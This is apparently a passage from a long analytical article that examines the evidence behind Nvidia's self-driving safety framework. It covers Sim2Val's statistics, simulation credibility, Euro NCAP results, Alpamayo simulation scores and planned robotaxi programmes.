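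This check is sensible, but it covers only what the real car did. Once engineers insert a cyclist or make the car turn earlier, they have no real result for comparison. They also lack one for scenes from OmniDreams, a model that Nvidia introduced in June 2026 to generate realistic scenes of rare events. Randomness in the driving model can also produce differences that the simulator didn't cause, so engineers may need to hold the random choices constant or repeat each run many times.

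### Sim2Val

Nvidia has also developed a way to combine a few expensive road tests with many cheap simulations. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical technique called control variates to estimate an average, such as how close the car typically comes to other vehicles.

The method needs n real drives that engineers have also simulated, plus k additional simulations. F is the real measurement and G the simulated one. The estimate is:

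estimate = average F in the paired drives + β × (average G in the extra simulations − average G in the paired drives)

Suppose the paired drives happened to take place in light traffic, and the simulator gives an average distance of 12 metres for them but 11 metres across the extra simulations. The average from the real drives is then probably too high as well, so with β at 1, the method lowers it by 1 metre. The simulated distances only have to rise and fall with the real ones. If the simulator always adds 2 metres, the correction stays the same, because the error appears in both averages of G and cancels out.

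The best value of β is:

β = k / (k + n) × Cov(G, F) / Var(G)

Cov(G, F) measures how the real and simulated values vary together, and Var(G) how much the simulated values vary. With this β, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is:

Var(estimate) = Var(F) / n × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between F and G. If ρ is zero, simulation doesn't help. Even unlimited simulation can reduce the variance by at most 25 per cent if ρ is 0.5, and by at most 81 per cent if ρ is 0.9.

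Luo and colleagues, who all work at Nvidia, tested this with 138 real drives through intersections and 781 additional simulations. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9 per cent. Matching that precision with road tests alone would have taken 807 drives, almost six times as many. On curvy roads, with 75 real drives, the variance fell by 69.5 per cent. They also measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane and reported similar gains, although one of those figures doesn't match the variances printed beside it.

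The savings are much smaller when the simulator predicts real results poorly. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance hardly changed. Luo and colleagues then trained a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and the variance fell by about 6 per cent. Training such a function leaves fewer paired tests for the estimate, since engineers shouldn't use the same tests for both.

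The method was more successful on nuPlan, a public driving dataset, where it used open-loop results to estimate closed-loop ones, which take more computation. In scenes near long vehicles, 350 closed-loop runs with the method gave the same precision as 715 without it, and using the trained function reduced the number to 303. This experiment compared two kinds of simulation, so it doesn't show how well either matches real driving.

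Sim2Val estimates averages, which makes it hard to apply to rare events such as serious crashes. If F is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, every F is zero and engineers can't estimate the correlation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method focuses on mean performance and may miss safety-critical concerns, and they leave rare extremes to future work. The method also assumes that the drives are a random sample of the intended use, but test teams often seek out difficult scenes. A sixfold saving on average distance therefore doesn't imply a sixfold saving on proving a fatality rate.

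### Making the simulation evidence credible

An assessor has to be able to judge the whole set of tools, from the datasets to the analysers. Topan and colleagues take the structure for this from clause 7.2.1 of the new UN regulation on automated driving and Annex 5 of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. They organise the evidence in five areas. The examples in the last column are inferred from their description:

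| Area | What developers have to provide | Example for the intersection requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation and scope | Purpose of the simulation, its assumptions and limits, and the consequences of an error in the tools | The simulator covers cars and cyclists but not trams |
| Process and governance | Origin and quality of the data, software versions, and competence of the staff | An assessor can trace a reported collision to the original recording |
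| Technical verification | Evidence that the tools work correctly, including limits on numerical errors | Smaller time steps don't turn a near miss into a collision |
| Validation and uncertainty analysis | Comparison with real measurements, and safety margins where needed | Simulated and real distances agree to within a stated margin |
| Final suitability assessment | A conclusion about whether the tools are suitable for this claim | The simulator is suitable for dry roads but not for snow |

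Each tool has to be credible for the specific claim it supports. A simulator may reproduce braking distances well but render wet roads badly, so developers could use it for some requirements but not others. Nvidia intends to document this in a "Credibility Manual", with further manuals for the individual tools.

### Events missing from the data

Sixty thousand hours of recordings is not enough to find every serious hazard. If a situation occurs once every 100,000 hours, there is a 55 per cent chance that the recordings don't contain it. Nvidia therefore modifies recordings so that rare but foreseeable events appear often enough to test.

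Testing with modified scenes is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't directly give a failure rate. If the car hits the hidden cyclist in one of 100 modified scenes, engineers still need to know how often such scenes happen. If they happen once every 5,000 hours, there would be one collision every 500,000 hours, but if they happen once every 50 hours, there would be one every 5,000 hours. Topan and colleagues seem aware of the problem, because they base their statistical claims on real recordings and use modified scenes to cover rare cases.

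Unforeseen events are harder to test for, because an engineer has to think of a hazard, such as a sofa on the motorway, before adding it to a test. Fleet monitoring may eventually find the hazards that engineers missed, but only after release.

### New versions of the driving model

The rule of three assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test, so 60,000 good hours with one version of an end-to-end model don't prove that a retrained version is equally safe. Nvidia introduced several Alpamayo models in 2026, and carmakers will presumably update the smaller models in their cars too.

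Simulation is most useful here because engineers can run the new version through the old recordings in far less time than driving another 60,000 hours would take. Topan and colleagues designed standard connections between the simulator, the driving software and the analyser, so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the others. Sim2Val can also use results from an earlier version of the software as its easy-to-collect measurements, but it still requires some real drives with the new version.

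Reusing the recordings can also lead to overfitting. When developers fix the failures they find in a dataset, the software may improve on those scenes without improving much elsewhere. Even without overfitting, repeated attempts raise the chance that a version passes by luck. If 20 versions each fail exactly as often as the target allows, and each takes an independent test with a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Topan and colleagues list overfitting as a problem they have to deal with, but don't explain how they prevent it. The usual solution is to keep some recordings away from the developers and replace them regularly, which is expensive when the requirement is 60,000 hours.

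### Errors in a chain of tools

A real failure has to survive several steps before it appears in the results. Suppose the search finds 95 per cent of the relevant turns, the simulator reproduces 90 per cent of the collisions that would have happened, the analyser flags 98 per cent of those, and reviewers correctly confirm 95 per cent. Each step looks respectable. Together they detect only about 80 per cent of the failures:

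0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

A team that finds no failures in 60,000 hours can then claim only about one failure per 16,000 hours, and needs about 75,000 hours to support the original target. The calculation assumes the steps fail independently. If fog makes the labels, the simulator and the analyser unreliable at the same time, the loss in fog could be much greater than 20 per cent.

Nvidia measures the error of each tool and includes it in the safety argument. This is right in principle, but measuring how many serious failures an analyser misses requires a collection of known failures, which are rare, though engineers could create some deliberately. They should also avoid using similar models for driving and labelling. In October 2026, Nvidia presented Foundation4D, which labels multi-camera video without lidar, 凤凰网 reports. Such a tool reduces the cost of labelling, but it could miss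 the same badly lit cyclist as a camera-based driving model, leaving the analyser without a correct label to compare with the driving model's output.

### Risk shifted onto one group

A car can be safer than human drivers overall and still be unusually dangerous to some people. Topan and colleagues call this risk transfer. They cite an example from Koopman's book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* in which a driving system has a better overall record than people do, but most of its crashes involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. They suggest that such a system might not be acceptable.

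An overall target can hide this. Suppose people in such vests are near the car for 0.5 per cent of its driving time, and the car seriously fails once per 1,000 of those hours. That adds only one failure per 200,000 hours to the overall rate. If the car makes no other mistakes, it has a 74 per cent chance of passing the 60,000-hour test. The test includes only 300 hours with people in vests, so even a perfect result would rule out only failure rates above about one per 100 such hours.

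Nvidia addresses this by requiring an analysis of where the failures occur. Its software lets engineers trace an overall figure to the individual drives behind it. This helps if the test has produced failures, but not if it has produced none and the group appears too rarely to reveal a problem. Once someone suspects that vests are a problem, engineers could insert more people wearing them into recorded scenes. Someone also has to decide how much difference in risk between groups is acceptable, and the brief doesn't propose a limit.

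### The October 2026 release

Nvidia presented the framework as Halos SAFE, short for "Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation", in Berlin on October 21. Besides dSPACE, IVEX and TÜV Rheinland, which worked on the evaluation workflows, the wider group includes Volvo Cars, Mercedes-Benz, Jaguar Land Rover and the simulation companies AVL and Synopsys, according to Potter.

The method seems to have changed little, since the earlier brief already covered the same kinds of testing. The October accounts put more emphasis on using the same scenarios and performance measures in every kind of testing, and on letting regulators trace a claim back to a specific test. Nvidia also mentions "protocol-aligned testing", which presumably means following published procedures such as the NCAP tests. The list of partners is probably the more important addition, because a shared method would make it easier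 to compare evidence from different companies.

In a related project, Porsche is building a system for the Volkswagen Group that turns fleet data into datasets and simulation scenarios. Nvidia expects it to cut repeated vehicle tests by up to 90 per cent and development time by up to 85 per cent, according to 凤凰网. These forecasts don't measure how safe the resulting cars will be.

Nvidia's public material on Halos SAFE shows how the framework tests driving scenarios in simulation, but includes no results for an actual vehicle. Neither Nvidia nor its partners seem to have published a failure rate from the framework for any car that runs Halos OS, with the hours and confidence level behind it.

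## What tests and road use have shown

The best-known outside test of a car with Nvidia's driving software is by Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme that rates new cars' safety out of five stars. It gave the Mercedes-Benz CLA its highest overall score of 2025. Nvidia says 49 models were tested that year and that its software and Halos contributed to the result. Most of the published tests of Alpamayo come from Nvidia, and most took place in simulation.

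### The Mercedes CLA's safety rating

The CLA scored 94 per cent for protecting adult occupants and 89 per cent for children, according to Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2025). It scored 93 per cent for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and 85 per cent for "safety assist", which covers emergency braking for other cars, lane keeping, speed limits and driver monitoring. Emergency braking did very well:

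| Emergency braking for | Scenarios | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Adult crossing the road or walking along it, child running out from behind parked vehicles, person behind a reversing car | 8.7 of 9 |
| Cyclists | Cyclist crossing, with and without parked vehicles in the way; cyclist ahead at the roadside; car turning across an oncoming cyclist's path | 8.0 of 8 |
| Motorcyclists | Motorcyclist stopped or braking ahead; car turning across an oncoming motorcyclist's path | 6.0 of 6 |
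| Other cars | Car ahead stopped, slower or braking; car crossing at a junction; oncoming car, head-on or during a turn | 7.8 of 9 |

Two of Euro NCAP's cyclist scenarios resemble the left turn with a hidden cyclist. In one, the cyclist emerges from behind parked vehicles, and in the other, the car turns across an oncoming cyclist's path, but no scenario combines the two. Carmakers can prepare for the tests because Euro NCAP publishes its procedures, and a few runs of each scenario can't establish a failure rate.

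Emergency braking makes up only 32 of the 170 points available before weighting. About three quarters of the points are for protecting people in a crash and getting them out afterwards, with features such as airbags, child seats and a bonnet that lifts when it hits a pedestrian. Euro NCAP (2026) chooses the best performer by adding up the weighted scores from all four categories.

It's hard to tell how much Nvidia contributed to the result. In Nvidia's post about the award, Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, credited five years of collaboration between the companies. Mercedes-Benz emphasises in *All-new electric CLA is the safest car tested in 2025* (2026) that it redesigned the car from the ground up, including the safety features. Euro NCAP's datasheet lists the functions under names such as "Brake Assist" and "Active Lane Assist" and doesn't mention Nvidia. Nvidia hasn't said which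 of the tested functions ran its software.

Two other results make the award weaker evidence for Nvidia's design in particular. The previous CLA was the best small family car of 2019, years before Nvidia's DRIVE AV software debuted in the new one. Euro NCAP also said that Tesla, which develops its own driving software, was "only fractionally behind" in 2025. The CLA's score is consistent with Nvidia's dual-stack architecture working well, but good emergency braking evidently doesn't require that architecture.

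The rating is of limited use for judging a robotaxi because the CLA has a human at the wheel. The tests end once the car avoids or hits the obstacle, so they don't show whether software could then drive the car out of a traffic lane. They also don't show whether the car would reject a bad plan from Alpamayo. Euro NCAP rates cars, not software, although Nvidia (2026) credited the stars to its active safety stack when it announced Halos OS.

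### Alpamayo in simulation

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced Nvidia's first reasoning model, describes tests in AlpaSim, an open-source closed-loop simulator. AlpaSim turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene and renders the camera views from wherever the simulated car goes. The model outputs a path based on these images, a controller steers the car along it, and the simulator renders the next images.

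Nvidia's researchers chose 75 difficult scenes with a lot of interaction between road users. Each lasts 20 seconds, for a total of 25 minutes of driving. A run ends when the car leaves the drivable area or has a "close encounter" with another road user. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the same data to output paths without reasoning.

| Measure | Baseline without reasoning | Alpamayo-R1 |
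|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Average distance between events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The reasoning model left the road less often, and that difference is probably real. The 25 per cent reduction in close encounters, which Nvidia reports in the paper's abstract, is a fall from 4 to 3 per cent. In 75 scenes, that is less than one scene, and the error margins are larger than the difference. (In its fact sheet on Alpamayo, Nvidia credits the model with 35 per cent fewer close encounters, but in the paper this figure refers to leaving the road.)

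The simulator also has limits that could bias the results in either direction. Other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the simulated car. If it braked earlier than the real one had, the car behind might hit it, which is presumably why the researchers also calculated a score without rear-end encounters. They discarded events in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the rendered images become less reliable there, but this may also have removed some of the model's worst mistakes.

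Nvidia has since improved the simulation with a learned traffic model whose simulated drivers respond to the car. It announced the traffic model alongside Alpamayo 2 Super. Developers can use it with AlpaGym, a system for training driving models in AlpaSim, so that a driving model's braking and steering affect what happens next. Nvidia also set up a public competition that measures how long a driving model can go without an at-fault incident.

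Nvidia tested Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 scenes, or about five hours of driving. The model scored 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 0.73 for the first Alpamayo and 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, which has less than a third as many parameters. The gain over Alpamayo 1.5 is small enough that the error margins overlap. If the score still means kilometres between events, as it did in the paper, the newest model had an event about every 1.5 kilometres. Nvidia describes the scenes as rare and difficult, so the car would have far fewer events per kilometre in ordinary traffic, but the score doesn't show how many fewer.

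*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper on a competing model, reports much lower AlpaSim scores for Alpamayo 1.5 than Nvidia does. Alpamayo 1.5 had a close encounter in 37 per cent of runs and was at fault in 11 per cent. It scored 0.23, or 0.45 counting only the encounters that were its fault. The gap between 0.45 and Nvidia's 1.37 is far too large to be chance, so the two teams probably used different scenes, settings or scoring rules. AlpaSim scores are therefore only useful for comparing models run under the same conditions.

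The competing model had at-fault close encounters as often as Alpamayo 1.5. Reinforcement learning had cut the share of runs in which it left the road from 24 to 12 per cent, but it made less progress along its route, 48 per cent instead of 54. A more cautious car can look safer in such a test partly because it drives a shorter distance.

### Accuracy, reasoning and speed

Nvidia also compares the model's path with the one a human driver took in the same recorded scene. In the paper's difficult scenes, reasoning reduced the average error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 12 per cent. However, the model proposes six paths, and the researchers score only the one closest to the human's. A car on the road has to choose a path before it knows which is best. In a separate experiment with a small model, the researchers scored the most likely path instead, and the average error was about 2 metres.

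Alpamayo 2 Super is hardly more accurate than Alpamayo 1.5 by the best-of-six measure, with an error of 0.911 metres compared with 0.916. The newer model is better at answering questions about driving scenes. However, on Nvidia's own test of reasoning about unusual situations, it scored 0.433, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

The paper's 37 per cent improvement in consistency between reasoning and action was a rise from 62 to 85 per cent in the share of reasoning traces that matched the path. Adding a reward for safe paths lowered that share slightly, to 83 per cent, but reduced close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 per cent. When the researchers rewarded only good reasoning, another AI model graded the traces much higher, but the share that matched the path fell to 53 per cent.

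Reasoning also takes time. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path, including 70 milliseconds to write a reasoning trace of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). The baseline, which wrote no trace, took 29 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds, which is acceptable, but Nvidia measured that time on a workstation graphics card rather than a car's computer.

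The larger models are even further from use in a car. According to the model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), Nvidia has tested the model only on an H100, a data-centre processor, where it used about 70 gigabytes of memory, more than Thor's 64. The card gives no response time, and Nvidia warns in it that developers need to do more testing before deployment. The August fact sheet gives scores only for the large cloud models, not for the smaller ones that go into cars.

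A published figure may also come from a different model than the one it is listed under. Nvidia's catalogue entry for Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, repeats the percentages from the Alpamayo-R1 paper. The note "TODO: update the number when have 10B model" directly follows them, so they evidently came from a smaller model.

Nvidia's researchers also report that Alpamayo-R1 drove a test car through complex urban traffic without human intervention. That is encouraging, since many models that do well in simulation never get this far. The paper shows that the model can drive a real car, but it describes the drive only briefly and gives no mileage, so it gives little indication of how often the model would fail.

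### Measuring what the checks add

In the published simulations, the controller followed Alpamayo's path directly, without a separate safety check. The configuration that Nvidia published for Alpamayo 2 Super has no classical stack to approve or reject the path, and it switches off an optional step that adjusts the path. This is the right way to compare driving models, because a good safety check would hide the differences between them. But the results don't show how many of the model's mistakes Halos Applications would catch. Neither do the Euro NCAP tests, which rate the car's emergency braking without measuring how it corrects an end-to-end model.

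A direct test would run the same scenes with the end-to-end model alone, the classical stack alone, and both together. Engineers would count the collisions in each case and how often the check intervened when the model's plan was fine. The second count is needed because a check that stopped the car at every junction would score well if only collisions were counted.

Suppose the model alone makes 100 critical errors in such a test, and the checks catch 95. The best estimate is that the checks miss 5 per cent, but with so few errors the true figure could plausibly be between about 2 and 11 per cent. That would still be useful to know, but it is far from the one miss in 10,000 needed in the earlier calculation. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, the checks would have to catch about 30,000 critical errors in a row.

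This is more feasible in simulation than on the road. If the model made a critical error in 11 per cent of difficult scenes, 30,000 errors would take about 270,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or 1,500 hours of simulated driving. Making the simulation realistic would be harder. The classical stack may use radar and lidar, so the simulator would have to reproduce those signals as well as the camera images, including the glare, dirt and fog that could mislead both stacks at once. Many of the scenes would also have to be variations on the same recordings, which would provide much less evidence than the same number of scenes from different places.

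A smaller experiment would still help. Nvidia could publish results for its 913 scenes with the checks switched on, using the model that goes into the car. Even imprecise results would show outsiders whether the checks prevent most of the collisions or only a few, and how much they slow the car down.

### Driver assistance on public roads

The Mercedes CLA is also the first production car with Nvidia's complete driving software. At the start of 2026, Nvidia expected the car's Level 2 system, which can drive from point to point with the driver supervising, to reach American roads by the end of the year. The car's five-star rating doesn't cover this system, which is a different function from the emergency braking that Euro NCAP tested in 2025.

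Reports from journalists' rides, such as Se's in San Francisco, are useful for finding common faults, because a passenger will notice if the car brakes needlessly several times in an afternoon. They are almost useless for judging the risk of serious crashes. By the rule of three, an hour without a crash rules out only crash rates above about three an hour, which is far higher than anyone suspected. Company staff also usually choose the route or at least know it well.

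Customers' cars will provide far more evidence, but it will be hard to interpret. The American safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver-assistance systems. These reports can reveal a pattern, such as several cars hitting stopped emergency vehicles, and can lead to an investigation or a recall. But they don't include the total distance driven with the system on, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from them.

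The driver also affects the crash record. An attentive driver takes over before a bad plan becomes a crash, which makes the software look better than it is, but a driver who trusts the car too much may cause crashes that a robotaxi wouldn't have. Records of when drivers took over, and what the car would have done otherwise, would be better evidence about Level 4 than crash counts. Carmakers can collect these records and replay the situations in simulation, but they rarely publish the results.

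### Level 4 programmes in December 2026

Nvidia's most ambitious plan is still the fleet it announced with Uber in March, which is due to start in California in the first half of 2027 and reach 28 cities by 2028. Nvidia didn't say in the announcement whether the first cars will carry safety drivers. The announcement ends with the caveat that many of the products and features "remain in various stages" and that Nvidia will offer them on a "when-and-if-available basis". Companies routinely include such caveats, but this one also applies to Halos OS.

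One car intended for Uber's network is the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class. Nvidia says it is designed to support future robotaxi operations and calls its architecture "L4-ready". The term means that the car has the hardware and software design a Level 4 system would need, not that anyone has approved it to drive without a person or that customers can use it that way.

The largest plan in Europe is Bolt's Lucid fleet, which will use Alpamayo (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). Volvo plans private cars that will drive themselves from door to door on motorways, in cities and in car parks, using Nvidia's computers and sensors (Salisbury, 2026, *Volvo and NVIDIA expand partnership to advance automated driving*). According to Potter, the freight company Einride is using Hyperion, Halos and Alpamayo to develop the next version of its software for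 driverless lorries.

The state of the main programmes shows how much of the record is still to come:

| Programme | Driving software | Published status or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Los Angeles and the Bay Area | Nvidia | Launch planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Bolt and Lucid in Europe | Nvidia | Data collection in Madrid planned for 2027, subject to approval |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class for Uber | Nvidia | Car unveiled; robotaxi use planned |
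| Uber in Munich | Autobrains | Programme announced; regulatory approval needed |
| VinFast in Southeast Asia | Autobrains | Vehicles in development |
| Nissan | Wayve | Vehicles in development |
| Foxconn in Taiwan | Not stated | Deployment planned |
| HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia | Not stated | Deployment planned |

Nvidia announced several of these programmes in its June post on robotaxi safety. Most of the European projects still needed regulatory approval in October, according to Potter. Launches with another company's driving software may also provide little evidence about Nvidia's plan checks.

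### Nuro's driverless tests

Another Uber programme, easily confused with this one, is further along. On November 24, Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro announced that they had started driverless tests in the Bay Area (Moon, 2026, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*). Nuro's software drives these cars. Nvidia lists Nuro as a partner for its in-car computers and Hyperion, but that doesn't show which parts of Halos OS, if any, the cars use.

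The programme gives an idea of how long the steps before a launch can take. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro began testing the Lucid cars around the clock in December 2025, with a person in the driver's seat. In May 2026, California gave Nuro a permit to test the cars without a driver. Before using the permit on public roads, Nuro ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, where the scenarios included encounters with pedestrians and other drivers ignoring the right of way.

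The first driverless tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Uber's employees will ride next, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027, later than they originally intended. If there are no further delays, paying passengers will start riding 13 to 16 months after the first round-the-clock tests.

On the same schedule, Nvidia and Uber would have had to start supervised tests of their own robotaxi by about spring 2026 to launch at the end of June 2027. They may need less time because Nvidia has tested its Level 2 system in San Francisco, or more because the Level 4 car has different computers and sensors and must handle its own failures. Launching with safety drivers would make the date easier to meet but would provide weaker evidence about driverless operation.

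### What a driverless record looks like

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, already has a large enough fleet for a statistical comparison. In a 2025 Waymo study, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless service with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo employees did much of the work, and the human estimates depend on adjustments for where the cars drove and for unreported crashes. Still, the study provides a count of crashes, a known distance and a comparison with human drivers, all of which the public evidence on Halos lacks.

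Even this record is too short to demonstrate the stricter end of the fatality target in Nvidia's safety framework, which would take 300 million failure-free hours. At an average of 20 mph, 56.7 million miles is about 2.8 million hours, less than 1 per cent of that total. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can show that it causes fewer injuries long before it can show that it causes fewer deaths.

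Waymo's results can't be applied to cars on Hyperion, which have different software, sensors and operating areas. Nvidia's partners could collect their own results by running a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, which would match Waymo's 56.7 million miles in a little over nine months if each car drove ten hours a day at 20 mph. Those results would be most useful if the operators also published how often the checks rejected the driving model's plan and how many of those rejections were necessary.
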